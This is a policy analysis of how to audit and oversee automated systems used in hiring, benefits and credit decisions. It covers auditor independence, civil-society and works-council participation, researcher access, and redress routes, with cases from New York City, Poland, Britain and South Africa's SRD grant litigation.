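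Experience in other industries suggests that lenient auditing is a general danger. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at companies they had inspected before. Auditors who hope to sell other services also have a reason to please the companies they audit. The energy company Enron paid the same firm, Arthur Andersen, for auditing and consulting, and overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

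The best evidence for a remedy comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors in the trial were paid from a common pool rather than by the companies they audited, were assigned to factories at random, and had some of their readings rechecked. They reported more accurately under this system. The trial is strong evidence for these changes together, but it doesn't show how much the pooled fees achieved alone.

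Accreditation, under which a professional or public body approves auditors and can withdraw its approval, is weaker if nobody checks the auditors' work. Suppose an auditor earns €40,000 a year from a vendor and expects to keep the contract for five more years. Losing the client over a critical report would cost the auditor €200,000. A falsely favourable report would cost it €2 million in future business if the accrediting body found out. If the body detects 5% of false reports, the expected loss from lying is €100,000, so the auditor is financially better off lying. This changes once the body detects more than 10% of false reports.

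If a rule required the auditor to leave after two more years, the auditor would stand to lose only €80,000 by being honest, and a detection rate of just over 4% would then be enough. The drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn the system. Raji and colleagues find the evidence on compulsory rotation mixed.

For hiring, benefits and credit, the regulator should assign accredited auditors at random from those with the right skills and pay them from a levy on vendors and deployers. Basing the levy on the number of people each system assesses would keep it affordable for small companies. If the deployer is a government department, a body outside ministers' control, such as an auditor-general, should assign the auditors.

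Auditors also need training and common standards. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues favour accreditation by a professional body over state licensing, partly because licences tend to reduce the supply of auditors. They would also let public-interest groups, law firms and journalists qualify.

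To supervise the auditors, they suggest an oversight board similar to the one Congress created for accountants after Enron. Every audit report would go into a register, at least in summary. As an incentive, the accounting board does not publish certain defects in a firm's work if the firm corrects them within 12 months. An AI board could offer vendors something similar for faults found before release. It should not do so once people have lost jobs or benefits because of a fault, since they need to know about it to seek a correction.

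The design draws on 13 audit schemes from other fields, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that its parts may work differently when combined. Governments have adopted only some of it. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in October 2022, requires annual outside audits of the largest online platforms. The auditor cannot have sold the platform related services in the previous year and cannot serve for more than ten consecutive years. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do under New York's Local Law 144. Neither law uses the pooled fees and random assignment that worked in Gujarat.

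### Poland's Social Council

Civil society usually gets a seat on an advisory body, which is far less than tripartism offers. Poland's AI commission, KRiBSI, for example, will have a Social Council. Under the February 2026 draft law, according to interface, KRiBSI selects 9 to 15 members from candidates nominated by the Ombudsman, business chambers, trade unions, academic institutions, non-governmental organisations and others. Members serve unpaid two-year terms and can bring in outside experts, but their opinions do not bind the commission. KRiBSI has since announced on its website that recruitment has begun.

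The Council could supply the expertise on employment and public benefits that KRiBSI lacks. But KRiBSI chooses the people who are supposed to criticise it and can replace them after two years. Members are also unpaid, so a volunteer from a claimants' group may lose a day's wages to attend, while a business chamber's employee can attend on a normal salary.

Modest changes would make the Council much stronger. The nominating organisations could choose their own representatives, with seats reserved for unions and claimants' groups, and the state could pay members for each meeting. KRiBSI could be required to publish the Council's opinions and answer them within a month. Like Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients, the Council would still have no power to stop anything, but KRiBSI could no longer ignore its opinions without the public knowing.

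### New York City's task force

Members of an oversight body can contribute little if they cannot see the systems they are discussing. This was a problem for New York City's task force on automated decisions in government, the first in the United States, which ran between 2018 and 2019.

The task force began as a much stronger bill, which council member James Vacca introduced in August 2017. It would have made city agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials said this could create security risks and help people game the systems. A later draft called for a public list of systems instead. The version the council passed 47–0 in December required no disclosure and only created a task force, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019).

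That history comes from a shadow report, a critical review by a coalition of advocacy groups and researchers. The coalition wrote it before seeing the official report. It is not a dissent by the task force's members, although one serving member, Meredith Whittaker, endorsed it. The account is partisan, but the official report confirms much of its main complaint.

The task force had 17 members and three co-chairs, all volunteers. The co-chairs were city officials, and six city agencies also had seats. Members from outside government repeatedly asked to see real systems. At a council hearing in April 2019, almost 11 months after the mayor announced the appointments, the chairs admitted that the task force had not reviewed any city system or agreed on what counted as one. Richardson reports that the lead chair said the city did not plan to produce a list of systems.

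The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) describes the same dispute more neutrally in its final report. Some members strongly believed they needed examples, while others were concerned about privacy, security and trade secrets, or doubted that anyone could identify which tools met the law's broad definition. The task force eventually agreed on a procedure for legal review and examined four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments, but none from the social services department, which also had a seat on the task force.

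Members of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force disagreed about whether a proposed new city body should have enforcement powers, so the task force recommended giving the body only the functions that every member could accept. Because recommendations required consensus, the agencies under review could in effect veto them.

PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) reported that some former members wished they had accomplished more. Albert Fox Cahn, one of the original members, is harsher in Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*. "Spectacular" is arguably unfair, since the mayor created a post for an algorithms officer the day the report came out. In November 2025 the council unanimously passed another package of bills, at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of AI, according to Route Fifty's *New York City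 will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

Much of the trouble began with the law, which called for detailed recommendations from the task force but gave it no clear power to demand information. The law also did not require the city to disclose information if doing so would reveal trade secrets, endanger public safety or interfere with law enforcement. A government setting up a similar body should give it a list of systems before the first meeting and let members read sensitive files under a confidentiality agreement. The chair should come from outside the agencies under review. Members should decide by majority vote and publish their dissents.

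### Data for researchers

Researchers can find patterns that no individual complaint reveals, but the companies they study can often obstruct their work. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. Social scientists who tried to work with the company received late and incomplete data.

Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has given researchers vetted by a national authority the right to request internal data from the largest platforms to study certain risks to society. Neither this law nor the AI Act gives researchers a comparable right to data from hiring, benefits or credit systems.

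A limited version would be fairly easy to create. NIST, the American standards agency, tests companies' face recognition models through a controlled connection, without taking the models themselves. Researchers could similarly audit a hiring tool by submitting paired CVs, without seeing any applicant's data or the vendor's code. Studying real outcomes would require personal data, which a statistical office could hold in a secure facility.

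Research access complements the other rights but cannot replace them. A researcher who finds discrimination can publish the finding but cannot order a correction, and a benefits claimant may wait a long time for the study. The law should also protect researchers from vendor lawsuits when they test systems in good faith.

### Complaints for other people

Under the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a data protection authority for them. The Uber case began this way. Acting together spares each driver the burden of complaining alone and shows the authority that the problem is widespread.

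The need for authorisation is a serious obstacle in hiring, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them cannot ask an organisation to complain for them. The GDPR lets countries allow organisations to act without authorisation, and countries should do so for high-stakes decisions. The AI Act already lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not owe the complainant a particular remedy.

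To discourage weak complaints, the regulator could require some evidence, such as a pair of test CVs or several similar refusals. Requiring proof would block many valid complaints, because most of the proof is on the vendor's servers. An organisation should also be able to ask a court to review a regulator's refusal to investigate. Otherwise the regulator could ignore its complaints.

### Works councils and unions

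Employees in some countries already have a right close to tripartism. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the staff's elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The employer also needs the council's approval for general criteria for hiring, transferring or dismissing people, and since 2021 this has expressly included criteria that AI produces. When the council has to assess an AI system, it can consult an expert at the employer's expense.

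This is much stronger than advice because the employer cannot go ahead while the council is waiting for an answer. The paid expert matters almost as much, since a warehouse worker on the council can't be expected to check a ranking model alone. Workers elsewhere in the EU get less from the AI Act, which requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work but does not require their consent.

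Works councils are less suitable for overseeing recruitment. Current employees elect them, so rejected applicants have no vote, and a council may prefer criteria that favour colleagues seeking promotion. Many small companies have no council. A group that represents applicants, such as an organisation for disabled jobseekers, should have the right to see test results and object. Bank customers and benefit claimants have no equivalent of a works council, so public-interest groups matter more in banking and benefits.

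### Dividing the powers

The regulator should keep the final decision on orders and settlements. An outside group with a veto could delay an urgent correction, and nobody could vote the group out or hold a minister responsible for its decisions. A right to object before a settlement takes effect, followed by a right to appeal, gives the group most of the benefit of a veto. A two-week deadline for objections would prevent long delays, and the regulator could suspend a harmful system in the meantime.

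The works council is the exception, because it shares decisions with the employer about the tools used on its own members. The table shows how the powers could fit together:

| Participant | May propose | May see | May object to | May decide | May appeal against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A system and corrections to it | The evidence against its product | Audit findings and draft orders | How to meet the required standard | Orders and fines |
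| Deployer | A use for the system | The vendor's tests and its own logs | New versions and draft orders | Whether to use an approved system, and at what cut-off | Orders and fines |
| Assigned auditor | Corrections | The model, data, logs and staff | Missing or altered evidence | Its own findings | Loss of accreditation |
| Public-interest group | Systems to inspect and terms of a settlement | The regulator's file, with confidentiality where needed | A draft settlement | Nothing | A settlement or a refusal to investigate |
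| Works council or union | Rules for tools used on employees | Tests and results for those tools | Their introduction or a major change | Jointly with the employer, where the law provides | A deadlock, to a conciliation committee |
| Vetted researcher | Studies | Test access and protected data | A refusal of access | What to publish, within privacy rules | A refusal of access |
| Regulator | Tests and corrections | Everything relevant | A proposed or current use | Orders, fines and settlements | A court ruling against it |

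## Handling complaints and correcting errors

Public-interest groups and researchers can challenge a whole system, but a person harmed by it usually has only a refusal letter to work from. To get the decision corrected, they must find out that software was involved, obtain reasons, ask the deployer to look again, and then perhaps turn to an outside body or a court. Some people give up at each step, and overseers may then miss what would have been their first evidence of a fault. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* argues that AI rules concentrate on preventing harm and do too little for people after it occurs.

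### Finding out that software was involved

A job applicant who receives a one-line rejection can't tell whether a recruiter read their CV. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware of AI that affects them.

Under the GDPR, deployers must tell people about decisions that are both significant and solely automated. They usually do this in a privacy notice, which few people read. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will also require deployers of high-risk systems for hiring, benefits and credit to tell people when the system helps make a decision about them, even if an employee makes the final choice.

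The best place for this notice is the refusal letter, which could name the product and version and give the deadline and address for a complaint. An overseer could then see, for example, that 40 complaints about six organisations concern the same tool.

### Getting reasons

People in the EU can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The person must be able to understand which of their data the assessment used and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but providing a formula is not. If the credit agency says the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person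 may see.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if an employee makes the decision. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if EU law does not already provide such a right. It will have little practical effect before the duties for these systems start in December 2027, and nobody yet knows how much detail courts will expect.

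The reasons for a decision can also arrive after the deadline for challenging it. In both Britain and the EU, a deployer normally has a month to answer a GDPR request, and can take two more if the request is complex. A British benefits claimant normally has one month to ask the department to reconsider a decision. It would be fairer to start that month when the claimant receives the reasons.

People can't detect some faults even when they are given good reasons for a decision. A claimant can spot a wrong income figure, but an applicant who learns that an employment gap lowered her score can't tell that the penalty excludes more women than men. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not entitle a rejected applicant to know whether the employer hired someone else, though a court may count the employer's silence against it. Proving such a pattern therefore usually requires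 a body that can demand everyone's results.

### Asking the deployer to look again

An internal review is quick and cheap, but it achieves little if the reviewer relies on the same data. One example is South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, which pays R370 (about $23) a month to working-age adults who cannot support themselves. Software checks applicants against government databases and looks at deposits in their bank accounts.

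In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, a High Court judgment on the grant, Twala (2025) sets out the appeal rules. Refused applicants had to appeal online within 90 days and could not submit evidence that was missing from their original application. The application form did not accept extra evidence either, so someone whose cousin had deposited R700 for a family funeral could never prove that the money was not income. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow.

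*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Jason Brickhill, counsel for the organisations that sued, later said that applicants lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99% fail. He called this a "massive red flag". The failure rate is a reason to distrust the appeals process, but it does not show how many refusals were wrong, because a tribunal that checks the same databases again will usually reach the same result, whether or not the first decision was correct.

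The social development department replied that applicants who are refused receive reasons and can correct their details on the relevant database. Twala had already called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for keeping the government's databases up to date. A useful review needs new evidence and a reviewer who can replace the software's result. Australia's aged-care assessors could not replace it.

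Britain now relies more on review after a decision is made. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a deployer no longer needs a specific exception to fully automate a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data. The deployer must still give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Ministers can define "meaningful human involvement" further by regulation. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay.

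| | GDPR (EU) | AI Act (EU, from December 2027) | UK law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Significant and solely automated | Significant and based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | Significant, with no meaningful human involvement |
| Notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | The logic involved and the use of the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Information about the decision and the logic involved |
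| Human review | Yes, if the deployer relies on consent or a contract; otherwise it depends on the law authorising the automation | No separate right | Yes, on request |

In *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, Summers (2025), a researcher at the Public Law Project, criticised the British change shortly before it became law. He objected that a decision can harm someone just as badly whether or not it uses sensitive data. A benefits refusal based only on income data, for instance, no longer needs an exception. He wanted the amount of human involvement to depend on how much empathy, judgement or discretion the decision needs, rather than simply restoring the old rule, which he thought a poor guarantee of fairness.

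The criticism is largely right. The old rule applied even if nobody complained, but now people must ask for human intervention. The new safeguard therefore doesn't help someone who doesn't notice the error or is too ill to dispute it.

### Taking the complaint to an outside body

In Britain, someone who disagrees with the deployer's answer has a different route in each sector. A benefits claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal for free, normally within a month of the department's reconsideration. A borrower can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, also for free, once the lender has answered or eight weeks have passed. A rejected job applicant generally has to bring a discrimination claim in an employment tribunal or a data protection claim in the civil courts.

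The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) compares these sectors. The institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, asked the law firm AWO to assess what protection people would have in three hypothetical scenarios.

| Question | Software that manages work shifts | Biometric check for a mortgage | Benefits advice chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
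| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is the right practical to use? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

AWO assumed that an earlier data bill would pass, so the details are out of date, but the general pattern probably still holds. Credit has the best complaint route, but even there a person would struggle to find out what went wrong. A better ombudsman for job applicants would fix the problem shown in the bottom row of the table but wouldn't improve the top row.

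Another obstacle is working out which body to complain to. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. If each body takes complaints separately, someone who loses a job, a loan and a benefit because of one faulty earnings record has to make three complaints with three deadlines. A single entry point would let them describe the problem once, and staff would send each part to the body that can decide it.

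A single entry point also adds a queue. A borrower with a simple credit complaint would do better to go straight to the Financial Ombudsman, so using the entry point should be optional. When people do use it, their first contact should stop all the deadlines, and its staff should keep the case open until another body accepts it, so that people don't lose their rights while their complaints are being passed on.

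### The proposal for an AI ombudsman

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the British government to pilot an "AI ombudsman" as an entry point for complaints. The government planned to rely on existing regulators, which left nobody clearly overseeing recruitment, benefits administration or much of the private sector. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum was about to launch an advice service for companies, but people harmed by AI had no equivalent.

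The ombudsman would help people resolve complaints, refer them to a regulator when it could not, and tell the government what kinds of harm people were reporting. It would work with existing ombudsmen and draw on their expertise. The institute also suggested that a "backstop regulator" linked to the ombudsman could enforce the government's AI principles where no other regulator did. The institute considered the pilot a modest investment.

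The gap it identified has lasted. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that some people harmed by AI would still be unable to get redress. It proposed a new regulator and an AI bill.

However, the ombudsman's name suggests that it handles complaints about AI, and people who are wrongly refused rarely know what kind of software made the decision. Staff would have to investigate the technology before deciding whether to accept a case, and a scheme as simple as Robodebt might not count as AI. Defining the remit as automated decisions, or high-stakes decisions of any kind, would avoid these problems.

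The ombudsman's role is also unclear. The institute wanted a body mandated to represent the individual, whereas regulators balance different interests. But ombudsmen are usually impartial, and a company would have good reason to reject a ruling from its opponent's representative. A pilot could provide advice and advocacy and leave rulings to the Financial Ombudsman or a tribunal. For hiring, however, someone would still have to create a cheap body that can rule on complaints.

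Another institution could make the system more confusing. The UK's Ethics and Integrity Commission is already reviewing the country's ombudsmen, and the Institute for Government's *The Ethics and Integrity Commission is right to review the ombuds landscape* supports the review. Requiring existing bodies to forward complaints to one another and record them in the same way might provide much of the benefit of a new office. That would be the better first step for credit and welfare benefits, which already have working complaint routes. It would not help job applicants much, so a pilot of the new office should start with them.

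### Going to court

Courts can strike down the rule behind a decision, which most ombudsmen cannot do, but they are also the hardest step to reach. The Legal Education Foundation, a British charity that commissioned research on automated public decisions in 2021, found that seeking redress was complex and expensive and that the redress itself was limited. Few people will pay a lawyer to recover a small monthly benefit, so challenges to whole systems usually depend on organisations.

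In July 2023, the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a social security campaign group, sued South Africa's social development minister and its social security agency, SASSA, over the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant. The finance minister was later added as a defendant. The claim included testimonies from 79 people, according to Daily Maverick (2026). Bank records and personal accounts were enough to show what the grant's checks got wrong, so the two organisations did not have to prove a fault in the code.

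On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour. He found that:

- the database checks were unlawful, because both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable and SASSA refused people without verifying the entries
- the bank check was unlawful, because it treated every deposit as income, including money that someone held for a relative
- applicants must be able to apply at SASSA's offices as well as online
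- appellants must be able to submit new evidence
- the government must plan to raise the grant and the income limit, and to end delays in paying approved applicants

Twala also concluded that the government used these barriers to reduce the number of recipients and save money. It had estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for 10.5 million. The National Treasury maintained that the checks only prevented fraud and waste.

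The system probably made many errors, but nobody has measured them well. The judgment cites a 2021 report suggesting that the system rejected about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in spring 2022, when new regulations took effect. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall in recipients to the digital process. But the new regulations also cut the monthly income limit from R595 to R350, which would have excluded many people even if the software had made no mistakes.

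The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, SASSA's side argued that payments would stop if the court changed the verification method, since the whole programme depended on it. The argument has some force, because Twala struck down both automated checks and left SASSA mainly with applicants' own declarations. The two organisations had also proposed a narrower order for the bank check, which would have required SASSA to report on how it would correct the errors and to ignore the check's results until the court was satisfied. A court that worries about disrupting payments could use a similar order to protect applicants while the agency corrects the errors.

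Much of the appeal concerned money. Roberts reports a Treasury estimate of R93 billion to R109 billion for the wider changes, while *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) gives a figure of up to R139 billion a year. Most of that would pay for higher grants and more recipients, so the cost is a weak argument for keeping an inaccurate check. According to Damons, the judges also asked whether it was fair to require online applications from people too poor to own a phone. The government pointed to kiosks at SASSA's offices, but Brickhill replied that only some offices had them.

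The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the appeal to advise the court, argued that an automated decision about survival support needs individual, understandable reasons. If the court agrees, the ruling could affect much more than this grant.

Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November 2026. An appeal normally suspends a South African court's order, so applicants have gained little from their victory so far. The department has also postponed its plan for a permanent replacement until the ruling. A fast internal correction would have helped someone who needed the grant in 2023 far more than the court victory has.

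### Using complaints to find a fault

A body that settles complaints one at a time can treat every complainant fairly and still miss the fault that caused the complaints. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims, and a software fault causes it to wrongly refuse 2% of them, or 2,000. If 5% of those 2,000 claimants complain and every complaint succeeds, the agency corrects 100 decisions and leaves the other 1,900 uncorrected.

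The 100 complaints are also hard to notice. If the agency correctly refuses another 20,000 claims and 5% of those people complain too, complaint handlers receive 1,100 complaints, and only one in 11 comes from the fault.

Patterns in complaints would be easier to find if every ombudsman, tribunal and regulator used the same codes to record the product and version, the type of decision, the apparent cause and the outcome. Staff should assign the codes, because claimants can't be expected to distinguish a missing earnings record from a badly chosen threshold.

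The overseer then needs a threshold that triggers an investigation. Suppose the code for "no earnings record found" normally appears in four complaints a month, and the fault adds ten. With a threshold of ten complaints, chance variation would cause a false alarm about once every 120 months. An overseer that tracked 50 such codes would have about five false alarms a year, which is manageable if the first step is a short desk check. Complaints would have an 89% chance of reaching the threshold in the first month of the real fault.

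If the agency then corrected the software by the end of the third month, the fault would have affected about 600 people instead of 2,000. A threshold works only if the overseer has to act when it is reached, so the rules should require the overseer to open an investigation or publish its reasons for not opening one.

Counting complaints is a less reliable way to detect faults that affect people who seldom complain. If only 2% of the wrongly refused claimants complained, the fault would add four complaints a month, and the total would reach ten in fewer than three months out of ten. The overseer should therefore also re-examine a random sample of refusals. One complaint should be enough when it shows that the rule itself is wrong, as tribunal members repeatedly found it was in Robodebt.

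### Correcting everyone's decision

Once the overseer has found a fault, it needs the power to reopen past decisions, including those that nobody appealed in time. The agency could write to everyone it refused and invite them to ask for a review, or it could run the corrected software on the old claims and have caseworkers check any whose result changes.

In the same invented example, the agency corrects the fault only after all ten months, and 40% of people answer the letter. The corrected software identifies 95% of the wrongful refusals and mistakenly flags 1% of the correct ones.

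| Method | Wrongly refused people reached | Files to review |
|---|---|---|
| Individual complaints | 100 of 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Letter to everyone refused | 800 of 2,000 | 8,800 |
| Corrected software, then caseworkers | 1,900 of 2,000 | 2,100 |

Running the corrected software reaches far more people than sending the letter and takes less than a quarter of the work. At half an hour per file, it would take 1,050 hours, or about 30 weeks for one caseworker. The agency should still send the letter to people whose records are incomplete, since the software may miss them.

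A power to reopen past decisions should cover only those affected by the same proven fault, because deployers have a fair concern that decisions should stay final in ordinary disagreements. It should also work only in the person's favour. Otherwise a claimant who was overpaid because of the agency's mistake could face a new debt, and people would be afraid to report errors.

Reopening decisions requires records, which deployers may be free to delete after six months. If decisions could be reopened only while their records existed, deployers would benefit from deleting them early. If a deployer has destroyed records it had a duty to keep, the overseer should presume that the fault affected the refused person unless other evidence shows that it didn't.

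The right correction depends on the decision. A benefits agency can pay the money it owes with interest and compensate people for losses such as an eviction. A lender can reassess the application and tell the credit bureau to correct its records. An employer usually can't give a rejected applicant a job that someone else now holds, but it can offer compensation for the lost chance and a proper assessment for the next vacancy.
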